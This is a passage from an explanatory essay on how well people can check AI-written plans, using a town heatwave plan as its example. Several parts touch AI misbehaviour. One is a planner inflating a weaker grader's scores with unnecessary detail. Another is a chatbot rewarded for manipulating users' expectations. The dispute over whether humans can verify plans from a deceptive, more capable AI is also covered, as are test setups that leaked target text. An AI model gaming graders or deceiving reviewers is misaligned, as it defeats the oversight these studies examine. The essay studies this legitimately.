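Newer models have overturned that result. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 new tasks modelled on those of an international planning competition, and checked every plan with a validator called VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three specialised planning programs solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Some puzzles had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the older tests. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro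 still solved 231 tasks. The language models used far more computing power than the planning programs, and even the best failed on about a third of the tasks.

Results on other tests vary. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) sets planning problems in Bangla with many constraints. Models that reasoned before answering scored between 80.3 and 98.7 per cent, while those that answered directly scored at most 30.9 per cent. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about things such as knots and enclosures. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 49.8 per cent on its planning tasks. On the easy planning tasks, the model scored 81.9 per cent and people scored 99.9 per cent.

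Language models also tend to produce a plan when none is possible. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, wrote tasks in ordinary language and used a hidden formal model to check every action. The best setup solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when the models wrote the whole plan in advance. When the models acted step by step and one impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40 per cent. They recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10 per cent of attempts. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, had found the same weakness in a range of open models. Some of the four models in the 2026 study were fairly old by then, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the strongest current models may do better.

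This matters to a reviewer because some requests can't be met. If the town asks for a plan in which four nurses visit all 600 residents in one day, it needs to know that this is impossible. If the planner always produces a plan anyway, the reviewer has to find out that the request can't be met.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and check them, trying again whenever it found a fault. Of the final plans, 55 were valid. GPT-4 caught about 16 per cent of the invalid plans, approving 38 of the 45, and wrongly rejected about 2 per cent of the valid ones. When the plan validator VAL did the checking instead, GPT-4 reached a valid plan on 88 problems. A follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), found that a model could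 do well without any criticism if it made many guesses and a sound validator picked out a correct one.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results by changing how the model checked plans. They told it to look up each action's preconditions, decide whether they held, and write down the resulting state, much as in the heatwave table. On one set of Blocksworld problems, checking this way and taking a majority vote of five checks raised the share that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent. A perfect checker would have raised it to 91.5 per cent. On a harder set, the same kind of step-by-step check without voting raised the share from about 56 to 79.5 per cent, while a general request to verify the plan raised it only to 57.5 per cent. In most of the remaining mistakes, the model approved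 a bad plan.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, studied which planning skills improve as models grow. In open models with up to 27 billion parameters, larger size and longer reasoning improved the ability to determine whether an action was possible and whether a plan was valid. Neither did much to improve the ability to determine which situations could ever be reached, which a model needs to recognise an impossible goal. The leading models are much larger, so the pattern may not hold for them.

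Theoretical work also helps explain why some long plans are hard for a language model to check. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, asked when a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn from short plans how to check much longer ones. They proved that it can if every action changes each fact listed in its effects. Under this rule, nobody can open a library that is already open, so a transformer can tell whether the library is open by counting openings and closings. Without the rule, a plan might contain two openings followed by one closing. The count would then suggest that the library is open, even though the last action closed it. Sarrof and colleagues showed that in some problems without this rule, transformers should not be expected to learn to check long plans. An ordinary validator avoids this problem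 because it updates its list of facts after every step.

Anyone who has a formal model of the problem should therefore use a validator. People need the judgement of a language model, or their own, mainly for plans that nobody can formalise. Scores on block puzzles are weak evidence of how good that judgement is.

### The dispute over very strong plans

Yudkowsky thinks that checking fails completely for the plans that would matter most. His essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Point 29 is that an AI's outputs take effect in the real world, a huge domain that people only partly understand, so people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

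Point 30 concerns pivotal acts, his term for tasks that would stop others from building a catastrophic AI. He argues that if people cannot already do such a task, the AI's plan for it will rely on facts about the world that they don't know, and they will not be able to work out all its results. An AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain. He concludes that humans cannot check any output powerful enough to save the world.

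He illustrates this with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the design would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics that nobody had discovered.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He counted contributions to alignment research among the outputs at issue. He argued that the claim does not fit practical experience of research and development, where checking a result is much easier than producing it in nearly every field. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives similar examples. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. A team may need years to build a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

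John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people get the intuition from NP problems, which are defined, roughly, as those whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is trivial to do, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

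The counterexample is less of a problem for a reviewer who can refuse. If she asks for a program that halts and gets one she can't understand, she can ask for another, since many programs obviously halt. The town can likewise reject any heatwave plan it can't understand, though this raises its false rejection rate. This policy works as long as some plan the town can understand is good enough.

Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't check any plan for a pivotal act that they couldn't have made themselves, but being unable to make a plan doesn't by itself make people unable to check it. For example, a ten-step plan that a computer finds among 10^13 sequences is very hard to find but easy to check. In his argument, people can't check the plan because it relies on facts they don't know. Whether people can check a plan therefore depends largely on why it was hard to make.

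Christiano's view fits well if the plan was hard to make because there were too many combinations of familiar things. For example, a reviewer might never have found the timetable that gets four nurses to as many residents as possible, but she can confirm that no nurse has to be in two places at once and that the travel times are realistic. Yudkowsky's view fits better if the plan was hard to make because it depends on something nobody knew. If the planner proposes a new drug combination for heatstroke, a doctor can read the instructions without being able to tell whether the combination works.

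Someone checking a plan can also run a trial, which considerably weakens Yudkowsky's point for plans on an ordinary scale. The thirteenth-century observer could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air. Much of the experience Christiano appeals to involves researchers trying an idea and seeing what happens. Yudkowsky answers that some actions allow no trial, because a failed first attempt would kill everyone. This is true of very few plans, but they include the ones he is writing about.

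A trial is also better at confirming the intended effect than at ruling out every harmful one. People could not have learned from feeling cold air that some twentieth-century coolants damage the ozone layer. In the Instagram example, a user can see that the site loads, but it takes an expert to look for security holes, and even the expert can't be sure of having found them all. Wentworth's argument is strongest for plans that have to be free of hidden faults, because the reviewer has to show that no such faults exist.

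People routinely accept this uncertainty in plans by other people. No one can foresee every consequence of a heatwave plan written by the town's own staff, but the town still approves it, partly because it assumes that the staff were not trying to deceive the reviewer. Yudkowsky similarly notes that nobody could guarantee the effects of a plan from an equally intelligent person who was trying to fool them. A reviewer who catches most honest mistakes might catch far fewer faults that a planner chose expecting her to miss them.

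Many public policies are easy to check in some respects but not in others. If the planner proposes to cool the town over twenty years by planting trees and removing car parks, an engineer can verify the planting distances and a botanist can say whether the species will survive. Neither can say whether rents will rise in the shaded streets and push out the older residents the plan was meant to protect. The town could approve the plan one year at a time, but this helps only with harms that appear while the town can still change the plan.

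## Can people tell beforehand which plans will work?

No validator can check the heatwave plan, so the head of public health has to read it and judge how well it would work. Two experiments have tested this kind of judgement by asking people to rate plans or research proposals, many of them written by AI, before anyone carried them out. In both, the ratings predicted the results poorly.

### Choosing between two plans

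In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people 300 questions. Half were mathematics word problems with several steps, and half were trivia questions that required people to link several facts. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, supplied two plans for each question. The plans averaged about three steps and told people what to work out without giving any answers.

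Participants first saw both plans for a question and picked the one they thought would help them answer it faster and more accurately, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the two at random and showed its steps one at a time. They had three minutes and could use a calculator for mathematics or search Wikipedia for trivia. The experiment produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

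Random assignment matters because people who like a plan may differ from people who don't. If the best problem-solvers liked short plans and used only those, short plans would look helpful even if they made no difference. But each plan had only eight or nine attempts on average, so one plan could still get stronger users than the other by luck. The same person couldn't try both plans, because she would know the answer after the first.

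Balepur and colleagues corrected for skill with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of an exam question from the ability of the people who answer it. They treated each question, together with one of its plans, as an exam item. The probability that person j answers item i correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_i(θ_j − β_i)))

where θ_j is the person's skill, β_i is the item's difficulty, and γ_i is how strongly success on that item depends on skill. Suppose γ is 1. A person with a skill of 1 then has a 73 per cent chance of success with a plan of difficulty 0, and a 50 per cent chance with a plan of difficulty 1. For a person with a skill of 0, the chances are 50 and 27 per cent. A computer estimates all the skills and difficulties together, so a plan gets less credit if its successes came mostly from strong participants. A similar formula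 covers the time people took to reach a correct answer. Because both plans are for the same question, the one with the lower difficulty is the more helpful.

The table shows how often different ways of choosing a plan picked the one that helped people more.

| Way of choosing | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, judging which plan would help a person more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
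| GPT-4o, carrying out both plans itself | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models, which score answers and mostly learn from people's preferences | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

The participants' scores are not clear evidence that they could pick the better plan, because coin tosses would usually score between 42 and 58 per cent on the 150 questions in each subject. GPT-4o did a little better, especially when it carried out the trivia plans, but it was still wrong about more than a third of them.

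The measure of helpfulness is uncertain, which pulls all these scores towards 50 per cent. If it identified the better plan in only 80 per cent of pairs, a perfect judge would score 80 per cent, and the participants, who averaged just under 54 per cent, would have been right about 56 per cent of the time. An error of that size would therefore explain little of their low score. The two plans in some pairs may also have been almost equally helpful, leaving little difference to detect.

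Balepur and colleagues found that people were about as fast and as accurate with a plan they had rejected as with one they had preferred. They could compare the two because random assignment often gave people the plan they had rejected. The result suggests that combining everyone's votes did not hide an ability to tell which plan would suit them individually.

Most participants could evidently reject a clearly wrong plan. Some comparisons included one as an attention check, and Balepur and colleagues excluded only seven people for failing these or other checks. Participants had trouble choosing between two plausible plans, which is closer to the problem a reviewer faces when comparing a capable planner's alternatives.

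### What made people prefer the wrong plan

Participants preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. They also preferred plans that repeated words from the question in trivia, and plans with little variety of wording in mathematics, which may have looked more structured. Balepur and colleagues found that five such surface features explained 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in participants' preferences, but only about 5 per cent of the variation in helpfulness in trivia and none in mathematics.

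AI judges depended even more on these five features, which explained 37 per cent of the variation in their preferences in mathematics and 58 per cent in trivia. In trivia, the AI judges favoured plans with more steps, although plans with fewer steps helped people more.

In 129 of the 300 pairs, most participants preferred the less helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues examined all 129 and found that some flaws appeared only when people used the plan. For example, one question asked for the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. The preferred plan used a single search, which took one user to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the answer.

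In other cases, the wording was misleading. One question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan told people to find his major films, and the other told them to find his biggest box office hit. Participants preferred the second plan, but five of those who used it searched for that phrase and found *John Carter*, a box office flop. Everyone who used the first plan answered correctly, compared with 67 per cent of those who used the second.

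People also preferred familiar methods. In one problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point baskets in each game, and participants had to find how many three-pointers she averages per game. Most preferred the plan that used totals for all 15 games and divided at the end, but only 30 per cent of those who used it got the right answer. The other plan began by dividing the points by the number of games, and everyone who used it got the right answer.

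These explanations for people's choices are the researchers' inferences. The researchers also found that a plan could be correct and still not help much. In 100 failed attempts by people and GPT-4o, most errors came from carrying out a correct step badly.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts who judge plans in their own field, with more time to think, might do better than people answering trivia questions. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this using ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from people and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found the AI's ideas more novel. Each idea was a project proposal with a method and a set of experiments.

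Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers chose topics they knew and received a random idea within those topics. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and the code. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from a person or the AI.

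The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The effectiveness score is a prediction before the work is done and a judgment based on the experimental results afterwards.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
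| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. For effectiveness, if the two groups were alike, a difference this large between the falls would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000, and a final difference this large would arise about 27 times in 100.

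These results are compatible because the AI ideas started well ahead. Their effectiveness score began 1.17 points above that of the human ideas and ended 0.66 points below it, so it fell by 1.83 points more than the human score did. Si and colleagues therefore have good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

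They also ran the comparison counting each of the 181 reviews separately, and the human ideas then scored significantly higher on every main measure except novelty. But each project had four or five reviewers, so one failed project could produce several low scores. Counting those as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

Reviewers were poor at predicting which human ideas would work, even though the ideas' average expected effectiveness was close to their average actual effectiveness. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was only 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so the proposals that excited reviewers most tended to do worse. These correlations are all rough because there were so few projects, but based on them, a funder has little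 reason to expect the highest-rated proposals to produce the best results.

This is partly because reviewers of a proposal often have to assume that the method will work. One wrote that a project would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was very hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs.

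Some AI ideas also got credit for work that nobody ended up doing. For example, one idea scored high on excitement largely because it proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a language model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced human ratings with automatic ones for six AI ideas and no human ideas, though leaving those six out did not change the main result. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the heatwave plan if she credits the promise to telephone 600 residents every day without asking who will make the calls.

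### How far the results apply

People in the first experiment had at most three minutes to carry out a plan, and the research ideas in the second were all about ways to prompt language models. The head of public health knows her town and can ask questions or run a trial before deciding. But she will see the results of very few heatwave plans in her career, so she has little chance to learn which of her judgements were wrong.

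The AI models are also old. Newer ones may write plans that work better, which could partly make up for the weakness in people's judgement. They may also write more convincing plans, making the bad ones harder to recognise.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) ran a related experiment with current models, but AI systems did all the work. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed 415 small experiments based on recent research papers. The models set a target for each experiment, estimated the probability of reaching it, and ranked their proposals in groups of five. Other AI systems then attempted all the experiments and judged the results.

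The models could predict the results to some extent. The average squared error of their forecasts was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used the usual success rate. The AI judges rated the models' first choice the most valuable of the five proposals in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent expected from a random choice. But the proposal that a model had written first was the most valuable about as often. A fresh copy of the model, given only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as well as the one that had designed them. Kanke's experiment had no human judges or executors, so it cannot show whether people have become better or worse at predicting which AI plans will work.

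Information about past results may help predict which plans will work. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of AI experiments, using more than 2,600 records. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27, and could help more than switching to a different model. A town could likewise give its reviewer records of how earlier heatwave plans turned out, though it would have far fewer records and the summers would differ.

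Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, took 26 research ideas that people had carried out and compared each with an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten cases, and letting the judge look up literature did not prevent this. Nobody had tried the rewrites, so some may have been better. But the judge could not see that the original idea had been tested in experiments and had held up.

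### Training on what people prefer

Poor judgement does more harm if developers use it to train the planner. In a common method, people choose one answer from each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose people pick the more helpful plan in only 52 of 100 pairs, but the shorter plan in 70. A planner trained on these choices will learn to write short plans much more reliably than helpful ones.

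The reward models that Balepur and colleagues tested show signs of this problem. In trivia, they agreed with the participants' preferences in 60 to 66 per cent of pairs, but picked the more helpful plan in only 51 to 53 per cent. The difference was smaller in mathematics, where some reward models picked the more helpful plan at least as often as the preferred one. The reward models picked the plan that worked better for GPT-4o in only 35 to 43 per cent of pairs, which is worse than chance.

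In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on judgements of its plans, without anyone carrying the plans out. They had a language model extract research goals from published papers, along with checklists of what a good plan for each goal should contain. The planner received a reward when a copy of the model from before this training judged that a plan satisfied the checklist.

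Experts in machine learning preferred the trained planner's plans to the original model's in 70 per cent of comparisons, and expected them to produce better results in 73 per cent. But they found the trained planner's plans clearer to carry out in only 44 per cent of comparisons, and more feasible in only 36 per cent. Nobody knows whether the training made the research more successful. The experts' expectations are weak evidence that it did, because the same kind of judgement failed in the study by Si and colleagues.

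As training continued, the grader used in training kept raising its scores, but after about 120 steps a stronger grader's scores no longer kept pace. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was inflating the weaker grader's scores. They used the version from step 100 instead. If an AI heatwave planner learned from one reviewer's approvals, that reviewer could likewise approve more and more plans without noticing that they had stopped getting better.

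Balepur and colleagues recommend using feedback on how well people do with a plan, not only on which plan they like. This feedback costs more to collect. Their user study cost $4,000 for 300 short questions. In medicine, collecting it could also mean trying bad plans on patients while the planner is still being trained.

A cheaper option is to simulate the results. *RLHS* (2025) points out that immediate feedback can reward a chatbot for manipulating what users expect to happen. It proposes simulating the consequences of a user's decision and asking for feedback after the user has seen the simulated outcome. The feedback is only as good as the simulation, and it would be hard to simulate how 600 older residents would respond to a daily telephone call.

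Training on real results has problems of its own. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that automatically tested ideas for training language models. A search that built on the successful ideas raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent. When the researchers instead used the results to train the model that proposed the ideas, its ideas improved on average, but its best idea was no better. The model had settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. The researchers also had to protect the code that measured success, because some earlier proposals had let the model being tested see text it was supposed to predict.

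A heatwave planner trained on real results might similarly learn to propose easy measures that rarely fail, such as handing out water, and avoid harder ones that could save more lives. It would also learn very slowly, because a town has only a few heatwaves a year and the number of deaths depends on the weather as well as the plan.

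## What changes between the plan and what people do?

A town can learn from the results of a heatwave plan only if it knows how far staff departed from the plan. Discrepancies can arise before the plan exists, when somebody describes the situation to the planner, and at every step after that.

### Facts that never reach the planner

The head of public health gives the planner the forecast, the register of residents and a list of buildings. She may not mention that builders are re-laying the sports hall floor in July, because she is thinking about heat and nobody asked her about building work. She may also leave out what everyone in her office knows, such as that many older residents ignore calls from unfamiliar numbers. The planner then writes a plan that is sensible given the information it has but doesn't quite fit the town.

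Such omissions are hard to avoid because people would need to know in advance which facts change the plan. A planner that asks questions first will find some of these facts. It could also list its assumptions at the top of the plan, so that the caretaker can cross out the sports hall.

### Why people have to interpret any plan

The person carrying out a step can also misread it, and more detailed instructions don't fully solve this. Suchman (1985) made the classic argument in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's designers assumed people's actions follow from plans in their heads. Suchman thought this confused plans with action.

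Suchman begins with an example from earlier anthropologists that compares two navigators. The European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it, and if something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. She argues that all action, however carefully planned, is like the Trukese navigator's because it depends on circumstances that no plan fully describes.

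Suchman compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will be standing in it, but the traveller still has to work out which bend in the road matches which line on the paper. Similarly, someone told to telephone the residents has to decide whether a daughter who picks up counts as a contact, and whether to believe a man who says he is fine but sounds confused.

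The town could try to define "contact", but people would have to interpret the definition too. Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood. The more precision he demanded, the more the students had to explain, and they eventually gave up.

People can also find sense in instructions that have none. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found coherent advice in the answers. When two answers contradicted each other, some decided that the counsellor had learned more in between or had a deeper reason. Someone who finds an odd step in an AI-written plan could similarly invent a good reason for it when the step is a mistake.

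Schmidt, in a sympathetic critique of Suchman, warns against unwarranted generalisations from her view and tries to define where it applies. Some steps leave little room for interpretation, and staff told to open the library at ten will mostly do so. Interpretation matters more when a step requires someone to judge a person or a situation, as much of the heatwave plan does.

### Skill and means

Understanding a step isn't enough to do it well. Balepur and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that most errors came from carrying out a correct step badly, even though those steps needed only a calculator or a search box. Physical work also requires skills that are hard to put into words.

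*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help untrained people with laboratory work that could be misused. Such models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, including tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

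The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Experts had predicted 27 per cent and skilled forecasters 12 per cent.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On one of the three tasks, 68.8 per cent of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without them, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

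Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Forty per cent of the people with the models never uploaded a picture, so the models often gave advice without seeing the work. But people who uploaded more pictures did no better on the one task where the researchers checked this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and users have had more practice with them, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

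Although a lack of skill can stop people from carrying out a harmful plan as well as a useful one, in the heatwave town it mostly does damage. A volunteer can follow a telephone script, but she may not be able to tell heatstroke from tiredness on a home visit, and adding instructions to the plan won't give her a nurse's experience.

### How small losses add up

The people with language models in this trial were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, yet hardly anyone in either group finished the core sequence. Long sequences are hard to complete even when each step usually goes well. If all n steps of a plan must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p^n. If people do each of 20 steps correctly 97 per cent of the time, they complete the whole plan about 54 per cent of the time (0.97^20).

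| Each step done correctly | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 97% of the time | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% of the time | 90% | 82% | 61% |

These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody fixes them. If staff notice and fix half their errors, each step effectively succeeds 98.5 per cent of the time and the 20-step plan 74 per cent. Errors may also cluster. If one team in 33 gets every step wrong and the others get every step right, each step still succeeds about 97 per cent of the time, and the whole plan succeeds at the same rate.

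Many steps in the heatwave plan don't depend on each other. If 3 per cent of the 600 telephone calls fail, 18 residents miss their call and the other 582 still get theirs. The water supply is more fragile because each step depends on the one before. Somebody has to order the water, take delivery, move it to the right place and hand it out. A reviewer can find these chains by asking what else would fail if each step did. An extra check is most useful early in a chain, while there is still time to fix the problem.

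### Leaving out and replacing steps

Staff also change plans on purpose. Researchers who study health and social programmes use "implementation fidelity" to mean the degree to which people deliver a programme as its designers intended. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) measures it by content, coverage, frequency and duration. If the town telephones all 600 residents every second day instead of daily, it has full coverage but half the planned frequency. Such shortfalls are common. In one residential programme for teenagers with drug problems, staff spent only about half of the required time on the prescribed activities, according to their logs.

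A good plan can look bad when people don't follow it closely. Carroll and colleagues cite employment schemes for people with mental health problems and a course for parents, all of which achieved less where staff delivered them poorly.

Following a programme closely doesn't guarantee good results. In *A secondary exploratory study of associations between patient- and clinician-reported clinical outcomes*, which covered treatments for psychosis, how closely staff followed a programme had no clear relation to any secondary outcome but one. Patients' symptoms improved less where staff more closely followed the model for managing antipsychotic medication.

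*Novel programs, international adoptions, or contextual adaptations* (Hasson, Sundell and colleagues, 2014) compared studies of 158 preventive programmes for young people in Germany and 139 psychological and social programmes in Sweden. In both countries, foreign programmes adopted without changes did some good but were the least effective type, even after the researchers allowed for study design and sample size. Adapted programmes and new national ones did better. Programmes were not randomly assigned to these types, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

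Like an imported programme, an AI-written plan may fit the town badly even if every street name is correct. This can happen if the AI learned from guidance written for many countries and its only information about the town comes from a register and a forecast.

von Thiele Schwarz, Aarons and Hasson (2019), in *The Value Equation*, distinguish adaptation, which is a deliberate change to fit the patients or the setting, from drift, which isn't deliberate. But a deliberate change can still be a bad one. Suppose a volunteer finds that residents don't answer calls from her mobile phone. If she calls from the library, whose number they know, she may rescue the step. If she sends text messages instead, she saves time but can no longer hear that somebody is confused, which can be a sign of heatstroke. If her instructions mention only telling residents where to go, both changes will look equally sensible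 to her.

Carroll and colleagues describe a compromise in which people keep a programme's essential parts and adapt the rest. Researchers can try to identify the essential parts by comparing results across several studies of the same programme. If nobody knows which parts are essential, Carroll and colleagues recommend keeping all of them. This advice is awkward for a new AI-written plan, because the plan has no results yet and keeping every part may preserve a poor fit with the town. The planner can at least list the parts it treats as essential and give reasons, which the reviewer can then challenge.

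### When a machine and a person disagree

People carrying out a plan will always meet conditions it doesn't mention, because a plan that covered every possibility would be too long to review. They may then get new instructions from several sources. This happened before a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided above Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

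Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When two equipped aircraft are in conflict, it gives them complementary instructions. The BFU's official *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructed what happened second by second.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend quickly. They began descending just as TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo plane to descend. A co-pilot without an assigned role on the flight pointed out that the system was saying "climb". The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told them to climb faster, and the co-pilot pointed this out too. The cargo crew had followed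 TCAS throughout, so both aircraft were descending.

The controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. He was working alone at two workstations, technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode for maintenance, and his direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres had been out of service. The cargo crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he didn't hear the message.

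The Russian crew's rules were contradictory. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but their rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. They had also been unable to practise with TCAS in a simulator. According to the BFU, they decided without taking into account that the other aircraft would very probably get the opposite instruction. Knowing how TCAS coordinated the two aircraft would have given them a strong reason to climb.

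Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so is too dangerous. Later guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL, *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, gives TCAS the same priority and includes an instruction for pilots to notify the controller immediately.

A clear rule hasn't ensured that pilots comply. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There*, used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classed only 38 per cent of TCAS instructions as followed. The share was much higher when they measured it 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), cites a EUROCONTROL study with the same 38 per cent figure and adds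 that 34 per cent of responses were opposite to the instruction.

The accident is weak evidence that people should obey machines in general. TCAS handles one narrow problem, has current data about it and coordinates both aircraft, whereas a heatwave planner relies on what people told it days or months earlier. If a nurse at the door of a flat sees something that contradicts the plan, she will usually be right. The town needs to agree on who decides in such cases before the heatwave, because staff may have little time to work it out during one.

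### Staff who take orders from an AI system

Some people already take daily instructions from an AI system. Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco, runs a shop there and a café in Stockholm with AI managers. Fortune (2026) reported that the shop's AI manager, Luna, hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay and legal protections, so their wages don't depend on Luna's judgement.

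Mona, the AI system that managed the café, made several mistakes that the staff had to deal with. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches made with fresh ones. The baristas began displaying its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them.

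The staff could evidently question the system and even mock it in public. They could also correct its cooking advice, because anyone who works in a kitchen can judge whether an egg will explode. But they objected to the eggs only after the system had ordered them, so they prevented an accident in the oven but not the wasted purchase. They could only work around some other mistakes. *Sprudge*, a coffee publication, reports that the system sometimes missed the deadline for ordering bread, so staff had to take sandwiches off the menu for the day.

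Mona also messages staff on Slack, often outside working hours, according to Sprudge. A barista can point out that a café has no stove, but telling a manager to stop sending messages at night may take more confidence, and a worker with a less secure job might not try. One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told Brooks in *The barista is human* that workers were "pretty much safe" and that it was middle managers who should worry about their jobs. If he is right, there will be fewer middle managers to stop bad instructions before they reach staff, and staff will need another way to challenge them.

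These experiments were small, the company that ran them has an interest in publicity, and a wrong order of eggs harms nobody. They still show how much work the people carrying out an AI's plan may have to do to fix it.

### What executors need to be told

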